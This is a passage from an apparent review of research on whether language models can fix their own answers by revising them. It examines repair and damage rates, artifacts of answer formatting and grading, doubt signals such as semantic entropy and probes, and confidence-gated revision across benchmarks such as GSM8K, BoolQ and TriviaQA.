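Revision can't easily improve accuracy on BoolQ. The models got between 78% and 91% of the questions right on their first answers, and every question has only two possible answers, so any change turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. To improve its accuracy, a model that starts at 85% must change its wrong answers at more than 5.7 times the rate at which it changes its right ones.

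Zhang's outcome counts include some clearer successes. The two DeepSeek models and the Phi model in this table are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering.

| | OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right stays right | 2,767 | 1,005 | 1,446 | 1,392 |
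| Right becomes wrong | 40 | 44 | 50 | 49 |
| Wrong becomes right | 96 | 130 | 301 | 213 |
| Wrong stays wrong | 367 | 140 | 449 | 592 |
| Repair rate | 20.7% | 48.1% | 40.1% | 26.5% |
| Damage rate | 1.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | +1.7 | +6.5 | +11.2 | +7.3 |

In all four cases the damage rate is below 5%. That is a much better balance than GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 showed in 2023.

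However, some of the Corr2Cause gains may come from models answering "no" more often. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B all score exactly 84.77% before revision, probably because 84.77% of the correct answers are "no" and these models answered "no" every time. If so, a model that starts lower can gain many points by switching answers to "no". The revision prompt encourages this, because it tells the model to correct its answer if the premise does not justify it. Qwen3-Coder-30B has the largest gain in the study, from 56.1% to 83.7%, which is just below 84.77%. Zhang does not report how often each model gave each answer, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

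The largest losses look suspicious too. Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, where random guessing would score about 50% because the questions are yes/no. Either the revision prompt made the model reverse most of its right answers, or the grading software couldn't find an answer in many of the revisions and marked them wrong.

When Phi-4-reasoning-plus revised its answers on GSM8K, it corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 correct ones wrong. This small net loss is hard to interpret because 650 of the model's 1,319 first solutions and 546 of its revisions reached the length limit before it had finished reasoning. In those cases, Zhang prompted it for a short final answer. The result might have been different with a higher limit.

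### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues provide the best evidence that intrinsic revision can work. They tested five models on tasks where they expected a second pass to help. Revision was most successful on Boolean satisfiability (SAT). Each problem lists conditions such as "x1 is true or x2 is false", and the model must choose a value for every variable so that all the conditions hold. A problem might have 19 variables and 40 conditions. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the list of conditions.

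The other two benchmarks in this table are BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Accuracy before → after revision (%) | SAT | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
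| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

On the SAT problems, every model improved significantly, and revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. It changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the problems. The gains elsewhere were smaller, and on HLE only DeepSeek and Flash Lite improved significantly.

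Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a baseline that used the same amount of compute, and they list sampling and voting among the methods they left for future work. For the SAT problems, we can roughly estimate how well a second fresh attempt could do. Suppose that each attempt succeeds independently at the same rate as the model's first answers, and that a program picks out any valid solution. Two attempts would then solve 57% of the problems for Mistral (compared with 65% for revision), 94% for Claude (94%), 95% for DeepSeek (93%) and 85% for Flash Lite (83%).

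This favors revision, because the calculation probably overstates what fresh attempts would achieve, since attempts by the same model tend to fail on the same problems. The models must have been checking their solutions quite well. But a program that checks SAT solutions takes only a few lines of code, so anyone with such problems could generate several solutions and test each one. The experiment doesn't show whether revision works better than that.

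The prompts are another concern. On BBEH, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine" and asked for the exact answer, while the revision prompt let it reason step by step. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts added no new information about the task, but permission to reason at length may help just as much. On HLE, where the first prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gains were 1.2 to 7.0 points. A fairer test on BBEH would let the model reason fully before its first answer.

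Across the BBEH tasks, revision helped more when answers were easier to check. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, rated each task from 1 to 100 on how easy its answers were to verify and how much reasoning it needed. The average gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the verification ratings and 0.54 with the reasoning ratings. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the tasks were in the same order on both measures.) Starting accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain, so these correlations weren't simply due to some tasks having more errors to fix.

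Individual tasks fit this pattern less neatly. Matching brackets got the highest verification rating, 83, but gained only 3.1 points. Zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house, were rated 36 for verification and gained 16.2 points, the most of any task. They also got the highest reasoning rating, 97, so their gain could come from the extra room to reason. Movie recommendations rated low on both measures and lost 4.3 points. With 23 tasks and only five models, the correlation supports the idea that checkability matters, but it can't separate the effect of checkability from the effect of the difference in prompts.

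Stav and colleagues also tested three word games, where there may be several reasonable moves and no obvious error to find. Revision helped most models a little. In Codenames, where the model gives a one-word clue to help a partner find three target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of its clues and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other models changed between 38% and 85% of their clues and scored higher. Claude changed only 2% of its moves in Hangman, so its tendency to revise almost every answer was specific to Codenames and the prompt used there.

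### Revisions that only make an answer readable

Some of these gains may come only from cases where the grading software could not find an answer in the model's first response, because the model ran out of space or copied a placeholder from the prompt instead of filling it in.

Chen and colleagues measured this by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

total change = changed answers + newly readable answers − newly unreadable answers

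"Changed answers" is repairs minus damage on the questions where the software could read both versions. "Newly readable answers" counts right revised answers whose first version the software could not read. "Newly unreadable answers" counts right first answers whose revised version it could not read. Each part is a share of all questions, so together they account for the whole change.

The largest gain among the main set of models came from Qwen3.5-9B on 400 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Accuracy rose by 14.5 points, or 58 questions. The software had failed to find an answer in about a fifth of the model's first responses, and 55 of the 58 were right answers that had become readable, while only 3 came from changed answers.

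The next table compares that case with four others. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and TriviaQA asks for short factual answers. The last column shows a further test in which every answer was readable.

| Change (points) | Total | Changed answers | Newly readable | Newly unreadable | Total with all answers readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |
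| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 | 0.0 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ARC | −4.0 | −4.7 | +1.3 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 | not tested |

The total change in accuracy can be misleading. The 2B model's accuracy on MMLU rose by 8 points, but revision lowered accuracy on the questions where both the original and revised answers were readable.

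The split is unreliable when the first response is unreadable, because the software can't tell whether the model had already reached the right answer or only found it during revision. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the text of both responses and added a short prompt for the final answer at the end of each. They made every answer readable by using constrained decoding, which restricts the model's output to valid choices, such as the letters of the available options.

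If readability explained the whole difference, the total change in this test should match the "changed answers" figure. It moved most of the way there. In the six cases where at least 8% of the first answers had been unreadable, the test closed between 55% and 85% of the gap, with a median of 71%. (The paper describes these as eight cases, but its table lists six.)

For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, 5.3 of the original 14.5 points remained, compared with the 0.7 points from changed answers. The 4B model's remainder was similar. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Revision may have corrected some answers that were unreadable at first, which the split would wrongly count as a formatting gain, or the short prompt may have affected the answers, since it makes the model generate something new. The real benefit of revision for the 9B model could therefore be anywhere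 from almost nothing to about 5 points.

Another test suggests that both explanations are partly right. Chen and colleagues took unreadable first responses and had the model continue from the words "Therefore, my final answer is". On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-4B answered correctly 63.5% of the time this way, compared with 19.2% after two full rounds of revision. On MMLU, the same model did better with revision, answering correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 41% when it continued from those words. They ran this test on an earlier set of responses and adjusted the grading software afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the constrained decoding.

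Formatting can also turn a gain into a loss. With Chen and colleagues' early prompts, revisions often ran out of space, and Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.8 points on GSM8K. With shorter revisions and more space, it gained 1.0 point. Formatting accounts for the whole difference. Laban and colleagues had a similar problem when they challenged models on their answers. Their software could find an answer in more than 95% of first responses but only 82% of responses to the challenge. They added a third prompt asking for the final answer, which raised the share of conversations with two readable answers to 97%. If they had marked the missing answers wrong instead, they would have measured a larger loss.

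Some effects of revision come from changed answers rather than formatting. On TriviaQA, Qwen3.5-4B gained 3.0 points from changed answers, and the 9B model also had a small gain. On three shared benchmarks, the smallest models (0.8B and 2B) changed between 4.5% and 19.9% of their readable answers, and the changes were harmful in five of the six results. The 4B and 9B models changed at most 3.1%, so intrinsic revision had little effect on them. Gemma-4-12B changed none of its readable answers on GSM8K, MMLU or a set of harder maths problems, although its total accuracy rose by up to 4 points.

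### An implausibly low first score

The largest GSM8K gain in Zhang's study was Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0%, which may have a similar cause. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the older Llama-2-70B initially answered 62.0% correctly on a sample of the same benchmark.

Other models have the same problem as Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 28 models Zhang tested on GSM8K, 18 got fewer than half of the questions right at first, including Qwen2.5-72B at 40.9% and Gemma-3-27B at 21.2%. Nine of the other ten are tuned for reasoning or mathematics. School arithmetic should not be this difficult for the 18 weaker models, which suggests that something in the set-up held back their first answers.

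Missing answers are probably only part of the explanation. Zhang checked the individual records for OLMo-3-7B, which scored 40.4%, and found only 18 first responses without a readable answer. The software may also have read the wrong number from some responses. That run limited each response to 256 tokens, and if a solution stops halfway, the last number in it may be an intermediate result. Chen and colleagues found a similar error in their early multiple-choice runs, where the software sometimes took a stray letter from unfinished reasoning as the answer. The general-purpose models may also have answered without writing out their working, which would explain why the reasoning models did so much better.

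Zhang has no such check for the Llama-3.1-8B run, so the cause remains unknown. Scoring can greatly change the measured accuracy. In the same study, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on GSM8K after revision was 37.1% when Zhang kept the first answer if the model did not propose a usable change, but 0.0% when Zhang scored the extracted second answers directly. For Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 36.1% after revision in one set of results and fell to about 8.3% in another. Zhang could not establish how the two sets are related.

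The 25.5-point gain is therefore poor evidence that Llama-3.1-8B can correct its own reasoning. If a longer limit or a better first prompt would have raised its first-answer accuracy well above 43%, revision only recovered part of the accuracy lost because of the set-up. The 35% repair rate and 19% damage rate from that run are equally doubtful, and they are a poor basis for predicting what revision would do for a model whose first answers are complete.

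## Does doubt reveal which answers the model can fix?

Even a doubt signal that finds every wrong answer can't raise accuracy unless the model can correct them. The chance of a correction can differ greatly between doubtful answers.

Two answers can look equally doubtful even though revision would help one and hurt the other. Suppose a model gives two answers that are each 60% likely to be wrong. The first is a sum, and revision has a 40% chance of correcting it if it is wrong and a 10% chance of making it wrong if it is right. Revising it raises the chance of a right final answer by 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 20 percentage points. The second is an obscure date, with the same 10% risk but only a 5% chance of correction, so revising it lowers the chance of a right final answer by one percentage point.

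A doubt signal could therefore predict that the first answer is wrong, that the model will change it, or that the change will be right. Only the last of these directly measures what revision can gain.

### How doubt signals are computed

This table applies the main signals to the wrong answer in the Canberra example, "1913", using invented figures.

| Signal | Example | Access needed | Extra cost per question |
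|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The answer's tokens have an average probability of 0.6 | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | The model writes "55%" | Text only | A few words or one short call |
| P(True) | Shown "1913", the model gives "True" a probability of 0.4 | Token probabilities | One short call |
| Agreement | Seven of ten samples give 1913 | Text only | Several more answers |
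| Semantic entropy | Ten samples form two groups by meaning, with an entropy of 0.61 | Text only, or also probabilities | Several more answers, plus comparisons between them |
| Internal probe | A classifier reads the model's internal state and outputs 0.35 | Internal activations and labelled training answers | Almost none after training |

Token probability usually means the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer's tokens. For an answer of n tokens:

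token score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

If "1913" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is their geometric mean, 0.6. Using the mean keeps long answers from scoring low just because they have more tokens.

An answer's token probabilities also depend on the text before it, as Kim and Kang (2026) showed in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They kept answers from five open models fixed and measured the token probabilities after different prompts. The average AUROC for token probabilities was 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that originally produced it. Stated confidence scored 0.702 on the same answers, so which signal looked better depended on the prompt.

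Getting a model to state its confidence takes only a prompt. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the prompt shows the model its own answer and asks for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Training can make such scores more informative. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) used training to raise the AUROC of confidence in individual claims from 0.541 to 0.667 on one benchmark.

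P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer and the options "True" and "False", and the signal is the probability the model assigns to "True". Without examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. If a service doesn't provide probabilities, a system can sample the verdict several times and count how often it is "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes this variant.

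Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. Semantic entropy extends this to answers with different wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped any two that implied each other, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". If p is the share of the samples in each group, the simplest version is:

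semantic entropy = −Σ p · log p

Semantic entropy is 0 when ten sampled answers all match and 0.61 when they split seven to three. It averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.698 for P(True). But the method can group answers incorrectly. When some samples gave the exact launch date of a television service and others gave only the year, it put them in separate groups, so a harmless difference counted as doubt.

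Probes can also replace sampling. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally for each token. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes work by Kossen and colleagues, who trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the model.

Signals that use more model calls often work better. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), stated confidence from Llama-3.3-70B used one call per question and had an AUROC of 0.522. P(True) used two calls and had an AUROC of 0.568, while agreement used five and had an AUROC of 0.752. But the ranking varies with the task. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's text, and none was best in every setting.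 All these comparisons measure how well a signal detects wrong answers, not whether revision would correct them.

### An experiment with all three predictions

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested all three predictions on the same answers. In the main experiment, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions.

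The model first gave a short answer without any reasoning and chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It then saw the answer in a new prompt and judged whether it was correct, Y or N. In a final prompt, it saw the question, the answer and the verdict, and was asked for the correct answer. The model did all three steps for every question, so this tested always-revise.

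Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% after revision. The published accuracies and significance test imply that revision fixed only about 17% of the wrong answers (roughly 300) but made fewer than 1% of the correct ones wrong (roughly 40).

Some of the gain may have come from the change in format between the two answers. The prompt for the first answer did not allow reasoning, but the second answers often included it. GPT-4o graded both, and its grades matched a simple text comparison less often for second answers (83.8%) than for first answers (93.2%). The experiment had no control in which the model could reason before its first answer, so it is unclear how much of the 3.7-point gain came from reviewing the answer.

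Token probability and stated confidence detected wrong answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74. The verdict was much less reliable for this purpose, because the model approved 68% of its wrong answers as well as 98% of its right ones.

This bias was weaker for answers that the model had not written. On a subset of 1,929 questions, it endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, and 2% of wrong answers unrelated to the question.

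The model's verdict on its answer strongly predicted whether it would change a wrong answer. The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed, but about a third of the changes in each group produced a correct answer. Revising only rejected answers would have excluded 328 of the 856 wrong answers the model changed, including some it corrected.

### Which changes succeed?

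The next table gives the AUROC of each signal for each prediction. "Verdict strength" is the difference between the log-probabilities of Y and N. "Combined" is a statistical model that uses all three observable signals. The probe used Gemma's activations at the line break directly after the answer.

| Prediction | Answers tested | Token probability | Stated confidence | Verdict strength | Combined | Probe |
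|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer is wrong | All 7,227 | 0.76 | 0.74 | – | – | – |
| The model will change it | 1,764 wrong answers | 0.508 | 0.657 | 0.907 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| The second answer will be right | 1,764 wrong answers | 0.526 | 0.567 | 0.740 | 0.724 | 0.751 |
| The second answer will be right | 856 wrong answers that changed | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.531 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The observable signals could predict whether the model would change a wrong answer, but not whether the new answer would be right. Among the wrong answers it changed, verdict strength predicted success with an AUROC of 0.531 and the combined signals with 0.475, which is no better than guessing. Verdict strength reached 0.740 across all the wrong answers, mostly because that set includes answers the model kept, which were still wrong.

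The probe did slightly better, at 0.614. A simplified example shows how small that advantage is. If a third of changes succeed, and the probe scores of successful and failed changes follow bell curves of equal width, then about 40% of the higher-scoring half of changes would succeed, compared with about 26% of the lower-scoring half.

Skipping the less promising half wouldn't improve accuracy, because all these first answers were wrong and a failed revision would only waste computation. Predicting success would help accuracy more when the system can't tell which answers are wrong. It could then avoid revisions that are unlikely to fix a wrong answer but might replace a right one. The system could also use a search engine for questions where the model is unlikely to fix its own answer.

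The result was similar for Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model that repaired 27% of the wrong answers it changed. The combined signals predicted successful changes with an AUROC of 0.575, and the probe with 0.679. Gemma's probe did much better on MNLI, a task with three possible labels for how two sentences relate, reaching an AUROC of 0.862 on the part that Kumaran and colleagues analysed.

It also reached 0.813 to 0.859 when Gemma corrected wrong answers from GPT-4o. But Gemma could have answered many of those questions correctly by itself, and 83% to 89% of its changes succeeded. Predicting whether a model can answer a question is different from predicting whether it can correct its own error.

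A probe for successful changes may also need new training data for each task. The probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.547 on MNLI, and the probe trained on MNLI had an AUROC of 0.477 on TriviaQA. An operator would have to collect revisions on the new task and label which ones worked.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also showed good error detection but limited repair. It used probes to flag faulty steps in solutions to GSM8K problems, then prompted the model to recompute them. The model corrected at most 11.8% of the wrong steps that the probe had flagged, and it kept all the right steps flagged by mistake.

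A model may contain evidence of the right answer without being able to produce it. Ruscio and Thompson studied factual questions that models of 1 to 8 billion parameters got wrong in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026). In a substantial fraction of failures, they could decode the first token of the right answer from the model's intermediate activations. They then used the known answer to strengthen that token. In most models, this made the token the top choice in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

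### What the causal tests establish

A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed Gemma's activations directly and measured the effect on its verdicts for 1,000 questions.

They chose the line break because of earlier work by some of the same researchers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined whether a model computes its confidence only when asked or stores it as soon as the answer is complete, and found evidence that the model stores it at that line break. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations there can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request for a verdict.

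The d′ score measures how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones, and is 0 if they don't separate them at all. It was normally 1.17, but fell to 0.09 when Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average. When they then restored the original activations at the line break in one middle layer, d′ rose to 0.89. Restoring the activations at the next token had no effect, even though a probe could read the verdict there too.

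Erasing the information at the line break alone had almost no effect. In some layers, erasing both that information and the activations at the last token of the answer did more harm than erasing the last-token activations alone. The line break therefore carries information that Gemma can use to detect errors, but the last token of the answer seems to carry much of it too.

These interventions tested only effects on the verdict, so they don't show that the activations cause a correction to succeed, or that changing them would produce better second answers. Kumaran and colleagues suggest using the probe to decide when a model should revise, but they didn't test this and report no accuracy, false-alarm rate or compute use for it. The probe's highest AUROC in the main experiment, 0.986, was for predicting Gemma's own verdict.

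### Confidence and commitment

A model's stated confidence may predict what it will do with an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. In a later prompt, each model could give its answer to a fictitious user or withhold it and reply "I don't know".

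Across 46 comparisons, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The gap was about the same in models that reason before answering. Token probability showed almost no gap.

This could happen even if confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below 60% confidence, its confidence will predict that choice perfectly, however poorly it predicts which answers are right. Kumaran tested this explanation in the four models that did not reason first by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder predicted the choice with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with a median of 0.49. The test relies on token probability capturing most of the available evidence about correctness, which is more plausible for these models than for reasoning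 models.

The result suggests a problem for gates that use stated confidence to trigger revision, although it concerns withholding answers rather than revising them. Such a gate may select answers that the model is likely to abandon, whether or not they are wrong.

### Errors repeated across samples

Agreement and semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If all ten samples wrongly answer 1913, agreement is 100% and entropy is 0, just as they would be if all ten were right. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for errors that vary between samples, and note that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

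Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples were all the same wrong answer. They tested how well each signal separated right answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from all other errors. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of questions.

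| Signal | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy on self-consistent errors follows largely from their definition, since all samples agree on them. The declines for the other signals are more informative. Even the probe did worse on these errors, and it scored only 0.69 to 0.79 on them when Tan and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other.

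Larger models don't seem to solve this. On science questions, varied errors fell sharply as Qwen and Llama models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

Reasoning can also make a model's errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Switching the mode changes how a model answers but not its weights. Althoubi drew eight samples for each question and calculated the chance that two wrong answers would match. With the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised that chance from 38% to 51% on competition maths problems and from 65% to 77% on difficult four-option science questions. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and both model sizes.

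Reasoning also reduced the number of errors, so the two modes were wrong on different questions. When Althoubi limited the comparison to questions on which both modes made at least two errors, the chance of a match still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data. Agreement remained a useful signal overall. On the maths problems, its AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without.

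Reasoning affected token probability more. Althoubi combined six signals to predict correctness. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best weight on the answer's token probability was positive without reasoning and negative with it. The model may have already settled on an answer during reasoning, so that a high probability reflects how firmly it settled rather than whether the answer is right. A gate tuned with reasoning off could therefore choose poorly which answers to revise once an operator turns reasoning on.

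A second model can help because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's activations. Combining the two probes improved detection of self-consistent errors, as the table shows, but it requires running another model whose activations are accessible.

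Variation between samples might also help predict which errors a model can fix. In Farquhar and colleagues' study, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, so it could at least produce the right answer. Kumaran and colleagues' chance-level result doesn't rule out using variation this way, because their observable signals didn't include agreement between samples. When an error is self-consistent, the model has already failed in 15 further attempts. Detecting the error with a second model doesn't give the first model the information it needs to correct it.

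## Is revising only doubtful answers better than revising all or none?

The best-known evidence for revising only doubtful answers comes from a single prompt in *Confidence Matters* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which told models to keep an answer if they were very confident in it and otherwise to update it. On GSM8K, this "If-or-Else" prompt raised the accuracy of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 from 74.9% to 77.1%. Accuracy rose to 78.5% when a third prompt pointed out any difference between the first and second answers and asked for the best answer. Huang and colleagues' prompt, which asks the model to find problems with its answer, lowered accuracy to 74.1%.

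Li and colleagues argue that asking a model to find problems in its answers makes it doubt correct ones. Their prompt lets the model keep an answer without criticising it first. When they added "find your problems" to the prompt, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 75.9%.

They also tested whether the effect of revision depends on the model's confidence. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 100 GSM8K questions ten times each, and an answer counted as confident if the runs agreed. They then told the model that its answer contained problems and asked it to fix them.

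| | Questions | First answer (%) | After revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 87 | 82.8 | 77.4 |
| Unconfident | 13 | 27.7 | 39.2 |
| All | 100 | 75.6 | 72.4 |

Revising only the unconfident answers gave 77.1% accuracy, which is better than revising all answers or none. However, the gain of 1.5 points comes from just 13 questions, and measuring confidence took ten runs per question.

The If-or-Else prompt needs only one extra response, and its result matched the ten-run signal on 95 of the 100 questions. But the system still has to prompt the model a second time for every question, so this isn't a gate in the usual sense.

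On the full GSM8K test, the If-or-Else prompt made the November version of GPT-3.5 more selective in its revisions. When asked to find problems, the model changed 6.9% of all answers from right to wrong and 4.1% from wrong to right. With the If-or-Else prompt, those figures were 2.7% and 3.5%, so it avoided most of the damage and kept most of the repairs. The net gain was only 0.8 points, from about 46 repaired answers and 36 damaged ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

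The next table shows average accuracy across five benchmarks: two sets of school maths problems, HotpotQA, yes/no questions about sports, and a task of joining the last letters of words.

| Average accuracy (%) | First answer | Find problems | If-or-Else | If-or-Else, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 70.3 | 66.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 67.9 | 64.4 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
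| GPT-4 | 85.1 | 82.5 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| Mistral Medium | 74.8 | 57.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |

With the final choice between two answers, accuracy rose in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Many of the gains were small, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance. With the If-or-Else prompt alone, accuracy rose in 16 combinations, fell in two and stayed the same in two.

Some gains may come from extra reasoning rather than from confidence. When the first prompt did not ask the June version of GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, the If-or-Else prompt raised its GSM8K score by 2.1 points. The increase was 3.7 points when the If-or-Else prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

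### A replication on newer models

In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested two Qwen models on 400 GSM8K questions, using the prompts and answer format from Li and colleagues' released code.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | If-or-Else | If-or-Else, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), original | 74.9 | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.8 | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5 | 85.5 | 88.2 |

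Neither model's accuracy improved. The 4B model changed its answer to only 20 of the 400 questions, so the prompt had little effect. The 9B model changed 38 answers and ended with about five fewer correct answers than it started with.

Formatting explains most of these small losses. The procedure requires the model to put its final answer between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen models also use for headings, so the grading software sometimes failed to find the answer. On questions where the software could read both answers, the 4B model's net change was zero and the 9B model gained 0.5 points.

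The replication shows that the gain does not carry over to every model, but it can't show whether the original result was wrong. OpenAI retired the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in September 2024, so nobody can repeat the experiment on it. The Qwen models also made fewer errors to begin with, but that can't fully explain the missing gain, because GPT-4 started at 92.5% on GSM8K and still gained 1.1 points with the final choice. A gain of that size would be only four or five questions out of 400, though, which the replication could easily miss.

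The released code also uses "confident" where the published prompt uses "very confident". In Li and colleagues' own comparison, "very confident" scored 0.7 points higher.

### Gates trained on past revisions

The If-or-Else prompt relies on the model to judge its own confidence. Zhang instead trained a separate classifier for each model and benchmark to predict from the first response whether revising it would be worthwhile.

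The classifier used several kinds of information:

- the average and lowest probabilities of the tokens in the response
- the gap between the probabilities of "yes" and "no", or the probabilities of different candidate numbers on GSM8K
- the length of the response and whether it had been cut off
- whether the grading software could find a final answer, and whether that answer matched the one the model rated most probable

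To train the gate, Zhang had the models revise their answers to labelled questions and recorded which revisions fixed an answer and which made it worse. A gate trained this way can learn when revision helps, rather than only when the first answer is wrong. But it needs new labelled examples for each task, and perhaps for each revision prompt.

The gate helped most with Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, where it scored 5.2 points higher than the first answers, even though revising every answer lowered the score. The revisions it allowed corrected 276 wrong answers and made 106 correct answers wrong.

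Part of that gain might be possible without revision. On yes/no questions, a classifier could use the same information to find first answers that are probably wrong and reverse them. Zhang did not test this baseline, which would take almost no compute.

On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gained only 0.6 points more with the gate than by revising every answer. Revision repaired 369 answers and damaged 24 with the gate, compared with 381 and 44 without it. If these counts come from the same run, the gate prevented 20 damaged answers but missed 12 repairs, for a net gain of eight questions.

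Revision raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score on Corr2Cause by 27.6 points without the gate but did not change it with the gate. This suggests that the gate blocked all or nearly all revisions, which is strange for a trained gate because revision should have helped in most of its training examples.

But the missed gain may only reflect a shift towards answering "no", which is the correct answer for most of the dataset's examples. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) labelled just 18.57% of them "valid" in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*

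These three cases are extremes. The next table compares all 78 available gates, using Zhang's published scores, with whichever ungated policy scored higher on the same model and benchmark. The last column shows the median share of revision text that the gates avoided.

| | Gates | Better than both | Tied with the better one | Worse than the better one | Median difference (points) | Revision text avoided |
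|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 25 | 19 | 0 | 6 | +0.2 | 57% |
| GSM8K | 28 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 0.0 | 8% |
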